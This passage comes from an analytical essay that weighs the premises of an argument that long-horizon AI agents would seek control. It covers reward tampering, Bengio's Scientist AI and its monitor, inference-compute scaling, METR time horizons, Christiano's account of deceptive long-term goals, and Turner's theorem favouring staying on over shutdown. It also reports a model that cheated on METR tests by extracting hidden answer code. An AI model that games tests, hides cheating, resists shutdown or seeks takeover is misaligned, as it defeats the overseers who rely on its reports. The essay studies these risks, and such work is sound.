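This makes any given harmful action at most 1/*q* times as likely as in the original source. If people would take a harmful action once in a million times and the agent picks from the top 1%, it will take that action at most once in 10,000 times. If scores follow a bell curve, its choices average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Picking from the top 0.1% raises this average to about 3.4, but also makes the upper limit on the harmful action's probability ten times higher.

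The guarantee weakens quickly over long plans. If the agent picks from the top 1% at each of ten steps, a harmful series of ten actions could become up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times more likely, so the limit is meaningless. Choosing among whole plans instead would restore the factor of 100, but the agent would then need a source of complete, mostly harmless plans, and none exists for a project that nobody has attempted.

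Risk aversion also makes an agent less useful, for a similar reason. Cohen's cautious agent plans for the worst plausible case, and some plausible hypothesis will usually predict disaster from a really new medicine or business, so the agent keeps to what people already do. If its list of plausible hypotheses doesn't include the truth, its caution may not protect anyone.

Pure imitation avoids optimising for a goal, and Cohen thinks a system trained only on text has no incentive to seek power. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), including Cohen, are more worried about imitation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they argue that a system that learns to write like people may also pick up human drives, including self-preservation.

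### An AI that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio's team proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain human writing without imitating it. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given what it has learned.

First, developers convert the training text into records of who said what. If someone writes online that a supplement cures cancer, they record only that this person made the claim. The Predictor must separately estimate, from all the evidence, whether the supplement works. Bengio and colleagues hope this will lead it to treat human goals and lies as facts about people. They specify what the conversion must achieve but don't provide a working method.

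Training then rewards the Predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data. Developers never adjust it based on what happens after people use its answers, so it can't learn that some answers bring about more convenient results. Extra computation at inference time can still improve the system's answers to hard questions without giving it a goal. A second component proposes intermediate statements, much like a chain of thought, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

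Finally, a separate program uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would increase the risk of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too great.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, because serious harm would require it to underestimate danger in many separate answers that all fit together. They prove a limit of the form

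$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. In an invented example, a harmful plan needs 20 false judgments, and a random predictor makes each one independently with probability one in ten. *R* is then 10⁻²⁰, and even if training multiplied it by a million, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be only 10⁻¹⁴.

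However, the judgments may not be independent. If a single misconception, such as the belief that a certain class of chemicals is harmless, produced all 20, *R* could be closer to one in ten. Nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. The paper also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, although people would suffer just as much from it.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. If a trusted system predicts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and cause one, but if it predicts calm, they may leave their money in. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose which to publish. Bengio and colleagues have the separate program choose, using explicit rules that people can inspect. The whole system therefore still needs a preference about what happens, which people supply openly.

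Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. The support for this claim is mainly theoretical so far. In late November 2026, LawZero's online research list contained no results from a Scientist AI prototype. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

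Anyone with access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent with a short program. The program lists some possible actions, uses the predictor to find which would most increase the chance that a certain company dominates its market in twenty years, carries out that action, gives the predictor the result and repeats the process. The combined system is a long-term planning agent, even though the predictor still has no goal.

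Bengio and colleagues accept this. They write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and they don't claim to show that such agents are safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists these agents as a current research direction.

An agent of this kind might avoid Cohen's original problem. Its builder could state the goal as a fact about the world, such as the number on the magic box, and an honest Predictor would predict that holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera doesn't change that number. This would help with premise 3, on misaligned goals, but not with premise 4, because control would still help achieve most goals and an accurate Predictor would predict that it does.

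The proposed protection is to check each action before the agent takes it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to install a software update, where the Predictor first estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty. But even if the check allows only actions with a very small risk, those risks add up. If each action carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, an agent that takes 1,000 such actions a day has a 63% chance of causing one within about 1,000 days. The check therefore has to consider whole courses of action as well as single steps. The check also protects people only if whoever writes the program includes it.

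### What a cautious developer would give up

Premise 1, that developers will build long-term planning agents, remains true even if only a few build them and most use safer designs. Safer designs therefore matter mainly because developers who have them lose less by not building long-term planning agents, including under a ban like the one Cohen and others proposed in *Science* in 2024.

Companies in 2026 were mostly selling agents. Fortune described a race to build increasingly autonomous systems that can do things such as book flights, and LawZero describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that can plan and act across almost every task people do. Customers usually want a system to book the flight rather than estimate which flight would suit them. But booking a flight or writing a program is a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense. A company could sell most of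 these products without giving agents goals beyond the task, so a rule against long-term goals would cost it little at present.

A rule that required MONA would have greater drawbacks. Developers have improved recent agents partly by rewarding whole attempts that succeed, whereas MONA rewards actions that an overseer predicts will help. The finished agent would be no slower, because the overseer is needed only during training, but it might be less capable. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on today's systems because they consider the danger too limited to justify the drawbacks. This advice is reasonable, but a developer who followed it would have to adopt MONA just when strategies beyond human understanding were becoming most valuable.

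How much a cautious developer loses by using a design such as MONA depends on premise 5. If Barak and Edelman are right that very long-range planning brings little advantage, the developer loses little and can still compete. If such planning brings a decisive advantage, the developer gives up much of it. Developers therefore have the most to lose from choosing safer designs if long-term planners are very dangerous.

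The disadvantage of a short horizon also varies by field. Zitnik notes that in mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. A short horizon is no handicap there. In biomedical research, each test is slow and expensive, so an agent that could plan a year of experiments might have a real advantage. Zitnik still expects scientists to choose which experiments to pursue. If laboratory work takes eleven months of the year and decisions take one, an AI that decided instantly would save at most a month, though it might also choose better experiments.

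LawZero's first product largely avoids the competitive problem, because it doesn't require anyone to give up agents. Be Giant reports that the product will watch systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and block actions it rates as too risky. Letting companies keep their agents could make the product easier to sell, but the long-term planners may still exist, so safety depends on oversight working, and premise 6 is that it won't. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio stresses that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which would require training it on the same scale as the leading models. LawZero's backing is 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, which is a lot for a nonprofit but very little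 in an industry that TRT World values at roughly a trillion US dollars.

Competition between states is harder to restrain, because no government can forbid another from building long-term planners. But if Cohen's argument is right, even the first state to build one will lose control of it, so a government that accepts the argument has little reason to race. The pressure to race comes from governments and companies that doubt the danger, or think they can control an agent that others could not.

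## Does more inference-time computation produce longer and better plans?

Osogami's case for regulating inference-time computation depends on premise 2, that this computation can give an agent much of its ability to plan far ahead. Researchers can test part of this by keeping a trained model fixed and varying only how much computation it can use on each task. So far they have done this mainly with tasks that take people from minutes to weeks, such as fixing software or breaking into a test network. Extra computation clearly helps agents finish longer tasks of this kind, but there is less evidence that it helps them choose better long-range plans.

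### What a larger budget buys

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Each model made ten attempts at each problem, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When its working text grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the software marked each answer right or wrong, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved.

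The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the top of the range typical of published tests to the study's limit. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks done by typing commands) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
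| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gain on TerminalBench looks small because the budget rose by little more than a third. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit, so the TerminalBench rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget is a better, though rough, guide.

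AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on its two software benchmarks by about 25%. Performance on SWE-Bench Pro had almost levelled off by 16 million tokens, but only after large gains at smaller budgets. Performance on HealthBench levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

Even if each tenfold increase in tokens brings the same gain, each extra token helps less than the one before. On FrontierMath, the 11.7-point gain took 9 million extra tokens. If the rate held, the next 11.7 points would take another 90 million.

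Newer models generally did better at large budgets, mostly because they could solve harder problems and solved them more consistently. They didn't always use fewer tokens to reach an answer. This matters for premise 2 because it suggests that training has made models better at using inference-time computation, and that the two aren't simply substitutes.

### Knowing when an answer is right

Some of the benefit depends on whether the model can find out when it has made a mistake. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the software marked them and by 9 when it didn't. Without marking, more than 90% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens. Rance and colleagues saw similar repetition in their experiments.

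McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the unmarked attempts, success rates fell on most benchmarks. If an agent can carry out only one plan, thinking of a better one doesn't help unless the agent recognises that it's better.

The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that used the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the budget raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 63% to 65% and worsened the results for the three newest models. These models seem to get more from a single long attempt, which is closer to long planning because later steps in a plan have to build on earlier ones.

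### Budgets and the length of cyber tasks

AISI's cybersecurity tests show how extra inference-time computation affects performance on longer tasks. In one test, The Last Ones, an agent attacks a simulated computer network and has to complete 32 steps to reach its objective. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

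McFadyen and colleagues analysed five models' attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and three of the models were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving, apparently because it couldn't do the remaining steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had also stopped improving, but only after completing a large share of the steps on average.

AISI also used a separate set of shorter cyber tasks to estimate how a model's task time horizon changes with its token budget. For current frontier models, the horizon at 80% success rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. At that rate, a tenfold increase in tokens lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 4.5. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one because it exceeds the longest task in the set, which AISI lists as 12 hours.

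Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range. With twenty times the tokens, it could complete longer tasks than frontier models could on the smaller budget. This is good evidence for Osogami's view that training alone doesn't determine how capable a model will be in use.

AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take. It describes this as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. But AISI also gives a rule of thumb that implies a steeper rise. By that rule, a minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's takes millions and a week's takes billions. The discrepancy makes it hard to estimate how many tokens a project lasting years would need.

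In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI, a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model made progress that earlier models couldn't by using up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

### How METR measures task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known estimates of task time horizons. It first times people with relevant expertise on each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

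$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for both 50% and 80% success.

The estimates have risen quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

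METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons longer than that. The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the model's horizon was only about 4 hours at 80% success.

METR has since added much longer tasks, an update it announced in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Earlier warnings that the longest horizons could not be measured are therefore no longer evidence that horizons have stopped growing.

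However, a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the horizon's rapid early growth.

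Cheating also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. A model that finds a forbidden shortcut may be capable, but we can't tell from its score whether it could have done the task without cheating.

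### Two simple models of reliability

A longer horizon doesn't have to come from looking further ahead. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*, so the length it completes half the time is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, and 99.9% accuracy extends that to 693 steps. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish at the same success rate, so that length could double every few months just because agents make fewer mistakes.

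The other model treats failure as something that can happen at any moment, at a constant rate. If an agent completes half of all 16-hour tasks, the chance that it completes a task of *t* hours is

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/16}$$

The model predicts about 18% success on a 40-hour task. It predicts 80% success at about 5 hours, a little above the 4 hours Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR's curve falls more slowly than the constant-rate model at long task lengths. With horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, *β* equals 1, and the chance of completing a 40-hour task is about 29%. For a task that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours, the constant-rate model gives less than one chance in 10³⁷, while METR's curve gives about one in 126. Both models roughly match what METR measured up to 16 hours, so those measurements are almost no help in predicting success on a year-long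 task.

Both models assume that the first mistake is fatal, so they don't hold for an agent that can correct its errors. Suppose the agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 now leaves a lasting error, so the task length it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. If checking its work doubled the tokens it used per step, it would complete tasks ten times as long using twenty times as many tokens. A constant failure rate also describes such an agent poorly, because a mistake may only delay it. In its original paper, METR attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

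Whether an agent can repair its mistakes depends on the task. A coding agent can run its program, see an error message and try again. An agent that has misjudged how a rival government will react may not find out for months, when it may be too late to undo the decision. More computation would help it check its reasoning but would not give it the missing information. AISI thinks the gains from extra computation may be smaller where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

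### Success on real research tasks

AI companies have started to report how well agents perform on work from the companies' own researchers, which is less tidy than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's September reading of OpenAI's results as flat is now out of date, because it was based on early figures that ran until July.

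Naam still finds a large gap between benchmarks and real work. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for vague requests and faulty tools. For Google, he estimates about 9 minutes. He calculates that a common way of projecting METR's results gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

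Both sets of figures can be right, because success falls slowly as these tasks get longer. If the failure rate per hour were constant, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 0.46², or about 21%, of six-hour tasks, but OpenAI's estimate for the longer group is 35%. Agents fail at many short tasks but complete a sizable share of long ones, so the 80% horizon stays short even when average success doubles.

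Agents' success seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single time horizon doesn't show these differences. Because of them, an agent that can do a week of programming may not be able to do a week of other work.

High reliability matters more for a takeover than for most research. A developer can use a research agent that fails half the time, because someone can throw away the bad results, but in the earlier hypothetical example, a takeover was worthwhile only with a success rate above 80%. OpenAI's figures don't isolate the effect of inference-time computation, because the company also introduced better models during those months.

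### Reasoning and looking ahead

An agent can reason carefully about each step and still choose a bad route. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, it might move from the film to the director and then to a city. The researchers gave the agent part of the network that was guaranteed to contain a correct route, and changed only how it chose its moves.

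The researchers compared four methods. The single-step method takes the move that scores best at that moment. Beam search keeps several promising partial routes but still ranks them by the scores of the moves so far. Look-ahead simulates what would follow each move before choosing. Their own method, FLARE, searches a tree of possible routes, normally three moves deep, and uses the results to revise its estimates of the earlier moves. It then takes one move and plans again.

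Some questions contained a trap, a first move that scored well but led away from the answer. The accuracy column shows accuracy on CWQ, a set of complex questions, averaged over four language models and two agent designs.

| Method | Fell into the trap | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
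| Look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all the methods failed when the researchers forced the trap. The methods therefore differed mainly in how early they committed to a move.

FLARE kept improving with a larger token budget, while beam search and simple look-ahead soon levelled off and single-step agents gained almost nothing. In one of the two agent designs, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 73.9% with FLARE, compared with 68.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o choosing one step at a time. In the other design, their scores were almost equal. This directly supports premise 2, on a small scale, because search at inference time made up for a weaker model.

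Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing moves by immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose move A scores 2 and move B scores 1, but A leads to a dead end worth nothing and B leads to a prize worth 1,000. An agent that compares only these scores will choose A, however large the prize is. Keeping more partial routes doesn't guarantee a better result, because enough dead-end moves could score higher than B to exclude it. Looking one step ahead would find the prize here, but a prize more steps away would require a deeper search.

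The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning isn't planning, but its proof covers only reasoning that ranks moves by a local score. A language model can also look ahead in its chain of thought, without a separate program to run the search, by writing out several plans, considering what each would lead to and rejecting the first one it thought of. The experiments used older models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which lacked the training in lengthy reasoning that o3 and its successors received.

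One of the paper's results also weakens the conclusion. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks through a series of commands, an ordinary step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and an agent with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, so training provided nearly all the benefit of explicit search on this test. The findings are stronger evidence that agents need some way to weigh later consequences than that today's reasoning models lack one.

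### Finishing a long task and planning against opponents

Carrying out a long task and searching for the best long plan make different demands on computation. An agent that does 1,000 steps of work needs roughly 1,000 steps' worth of tokens. But if it has *b* options at each step, looking *d* steps ahead means comparing *b*ᵈ possible sequences. With enough computation for *N* comparisons, it can look

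$$d = \frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

steps ahead. With ten options at each step, ten times the computation adds only one step. If an opponent can reply to every move in ten ways, it adds half a round of move and reply.

An agent needs much less computation to search if it can judge well which options to ignore. If it can safely discard all but two options at each step, ten times the computation adds about 3.3 steps instead of one. Wang and colleagues found that without such pruning, FLARE needed about 61,000 tokens instead of 21,000 to reach similar accuracy. Training can supply this judgment, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero still played far better when it could also search.

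AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, though, and FLARE had a network of facts in which every move led to a known place. A planner in politics or business has no equally accurate model. It has to guess what other people know and want, how they will respond, and which possibilities it has failed to consider. If its guesses are wrong, a deeper search may only find a plan that works better in its model of the world.

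*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) argues that deep uncertainty and the rapid growth in possible combinations are two basic limits on planning far ahead, for machines as well as people. Pilditch thinks these limits constrain the best possible performance, but that AI could still do better than humans. In 2024 he saw no positive evidence that it had done so.

METR's tasks leave out much of what makes strategy difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own account of how they differ from real work: software scores every task automatically, no task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the original tasks all came from software engineering or research. By contrast, people would try to stop a plan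 to gain power over several years, its resources would be limited, and one visible mistake might end it.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks don't test strategy against an opponent either, but they show that an agent can be very good at long, checkable work and still be poor at deciding what work is worth doing.

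An agent might get around this weakness by choosing a plan made mostly of parts it can check. In The Last Ones, it can tell whether it has gained access to another machine, and try something else if it hasn't. More inference-time computation already helps with attacks like that, and a longer campaign could consist of many of them. The agent would still have to evade people who were looking for it and adapting their defences. Persuading a government to depend on the agent for ten years would be even harder to check along the way, because there would be few clear signs of success, and the agent might get only one chance. The evidence for premise 2 is therefore good for plans whose parts an agent can test within hours or days, but weak for plans that depend on how people will react over several years.

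## Do long-term goals arise, and do they give reason to seek control?

An agent that can carry out a ten-year plan is harmless if it has no goals that far ahead. Premise 3 is that some agents will have misaligned long-term goals, and premise 4 is that such goals give an agent reason to seek control. Cohen's reward-tampering argument supports both premises for agents that maximise reward over a long horizon. Other arguments are meant to cover agents whose goals could be almost anything.

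### Long-term goals from short tasks

Barak and Edelman expect an AI trained on short tasks to care only about short tasks, as in their GPT-3 example. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that short tasks could still produce long-term goals in two ways, the first of which starts with cheating. Suppose a company rewards an AI whenever its software seems to work. This also rewards the AI for tampering with logs and faking user reports. The company may discover some of this much later, perhaps because customers stop returning, and train the AI not to do it again. The AI might then learn to be honest, or it might learn to cheat only in ways that stay hidden for longer. To hide its cheating for months, it would have to think much further ahead than its tasks require.

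In Christiano's illustration, 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and pass up small opportunities to cheat, while the other 95% have short-term goals and take them. If each round of checks removes half of the systems that cheat, those with long-term goals make up about 63% of the remainder after five rounds and 98% after ten. But if 20 of every 95 short-term systems are honest, the checks don't remove them either, and the share with long-term goals never rises above a fifth. The danger therefore depends on how easily training can find an honest system.

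Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore the problem Christiano describes. A company with a cheating AI suffers much of the harm itself, as it would with a dishonest employee, so it has a reason to look for the cause. One reply compares this to the overuse of antibiotics. Each company gets rid of the problem it can see in the easiest way, and everyone has to live with the problems that survive, as with resistant bacteria.

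Christiano's other route, which requires no cheating, begins with a model acquiring some long-term goal during training. If the model understands that training will change this goal unless it scores well, it has reason to score well, and it will behave like a model that cares only about its task. Almost any long-term goal could lead to good scores in this way, but few short-term goals would. In 2022, Christiano estimated a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

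Edelman accepted that this was plausible, but said it would have to happen extremely consistently for Hypothesis 2 to be true. Hypothesis 2 is the claim that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. Edelman is right about Hypothesis 2, but premise 3 requires only that some agents have bad long-term goals. If one powerful agent in twenty had them, premise 3 would be true, and the outcome would depend on whether that agent could defeat the other nineteen and the people using them. Christiano replied that a low rate is less reassuring if nobody can tell which agents are deceptive.

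Barak asked how a system trained on short tasks would acquire a long-term goal. It might pick one up by imitating people, as Bengio and colleagues fear. Developers also reward agents for completing tasks that take hours or days, which directly teaches them to pursue results that far ahead. But nobody has shown that this training tends to produce goals that extend decades ahead.

Christiano's second route also assumes that an agent will protect its goal from change. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has given up a goal isn't failing at anything it still wants. However, an agent that compares possible futures by its present goal will rank a future in which it keeps that goal above one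 in which it abandons it, other things being equal. Christiano is worried about agents of this kind, and the philosophical argument gives little reassurance about them.

### Goals that end with the task

Most AI systems so far seem to have a collection of short-lived goals. A language model works on a request, finishes it, and retains nothing unless someone has given it a memory. Many human wants are also short-lived. Someone who trains for a charity race rarely tries to make sure they will still want to run next year.

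An agent whose goal ends with its task still has a reason to avoid interference until the task is done. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. But a robot whose only goal is to fetch this cup of coffee has no reason to control the building tomorrow. People can't easily confirm that an agent's goal is so limited, because its work may look the same if it also has a long-term goal. A programmer may finish a program this week partly to pay for a house over the next thirty years, and this week's work would look the same without that plan.

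*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a related objection, that arguments about power-seeking tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal that determines everything else it pursues. Living things have many conflicting values, so they compromise and sometimes choose more or less at random. If AI agents turn out like this, an argument that follows a single goal to its extreme will describe them badly. An agent with many goals would still have reason to seek control, since money and freedom help with most goals. But it would be more likely to care about something that counts against taking control by force, such as honesty or a user's approval.

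### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove premise 4. Alex Turner, its lead author, later denied that trained systems seek reward. The paper uses a standard model of decision-making in which the world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

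Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state *s* as the reward it could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\* is the discounted total reward under the best policy. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting in that state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite.

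Their main theorem is about agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, so all that matters is where they end up. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes. Suppose relabelling states can fit a copy of the smaller set inside the larger, and neither set shares states with the agent's other worthwhile outcomes. Then most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. "Most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

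For example, suppose shutdown leads to one end state, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If the four end states have different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters of the reward functions. With 999 other end states, staying on would be optimal for 99.9%. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

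Heavy discounting weakens the result. Turner and colleagues note that at γ = 0 the agent looks only at the next state, so when rewards are independent and identically distributed, having more options later makes no difference. To see what happens in between, suppose every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown takes effect at once, but an agent that stays on passes through *k* ordinary states before it reaches its three end states. The chance that staying on is optimal is then

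$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma^k}{4}$$

The table gives the results for a delay of 50 steps, along with those for 999 end states instead of three.

| Discount factor γ | Staying on optimal, 3 end states | Staying on optimal, 999 end states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.99 | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| 0.9999 | 74.9% | 99.7% |

An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 is almost indifferent between three options and 999, because it gives very little weight to anything 50 steps away. This supports Cohen and Osogami's emphasis on long horizons.

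An action that leads to more power isn't always the best choice for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so an action that is much better for a few goals can lead to more power even if it is slightly worse for most.

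### Trained agents are neither random nor optimal

Developers choose reward functions to encourage what they want, not at random. A model trained to answer medical questions is more likely to end up caring about medical answers than about a random arrangement of atoms. Counting reward functions is therefore a poor way to estimate what a real agent will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that if most reward functions encourage harmful power-seeking, it may still be hard to find one that doesn't.

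That reply is unpersuasive because developers don't have to search blindly among the alternatives. But training could also favour control more than chance would. An agent switched off halfway through a task usually gets no reward for it, so training on long tasks rewards whatever keeps the agent running until it finishes. A goal shaped by that training might give the agent a stronger reason to avoid interruption than a randomly chosen goal would.

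The theorem is also about optimal policies, and no real agent is optimal in a complicated world. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe part of the world. They expect their main conclusions to carry over because researchers keep pushing trained systems towards optimality. Chess gives this view some support, since even mediocre players know that a queen is worth keeping whatever their plan. But they learned this by playing many games, whereas an agent could practise gaining control only on a small scale, by obtaining wider permissions or more computing time. It would have to infer from that whether taking over the world would be useful.

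Turner's later essay on reward raises a further difficulty, because the theorem describes policies that maximise a reward function. If training produces systems with habits and preferences other than pursuing reward, then counting reward functions doesn't show what those systems will want. One could count possible preferences instead, but that would require some idea of which preferences training tends to produce.

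### What random desires favour

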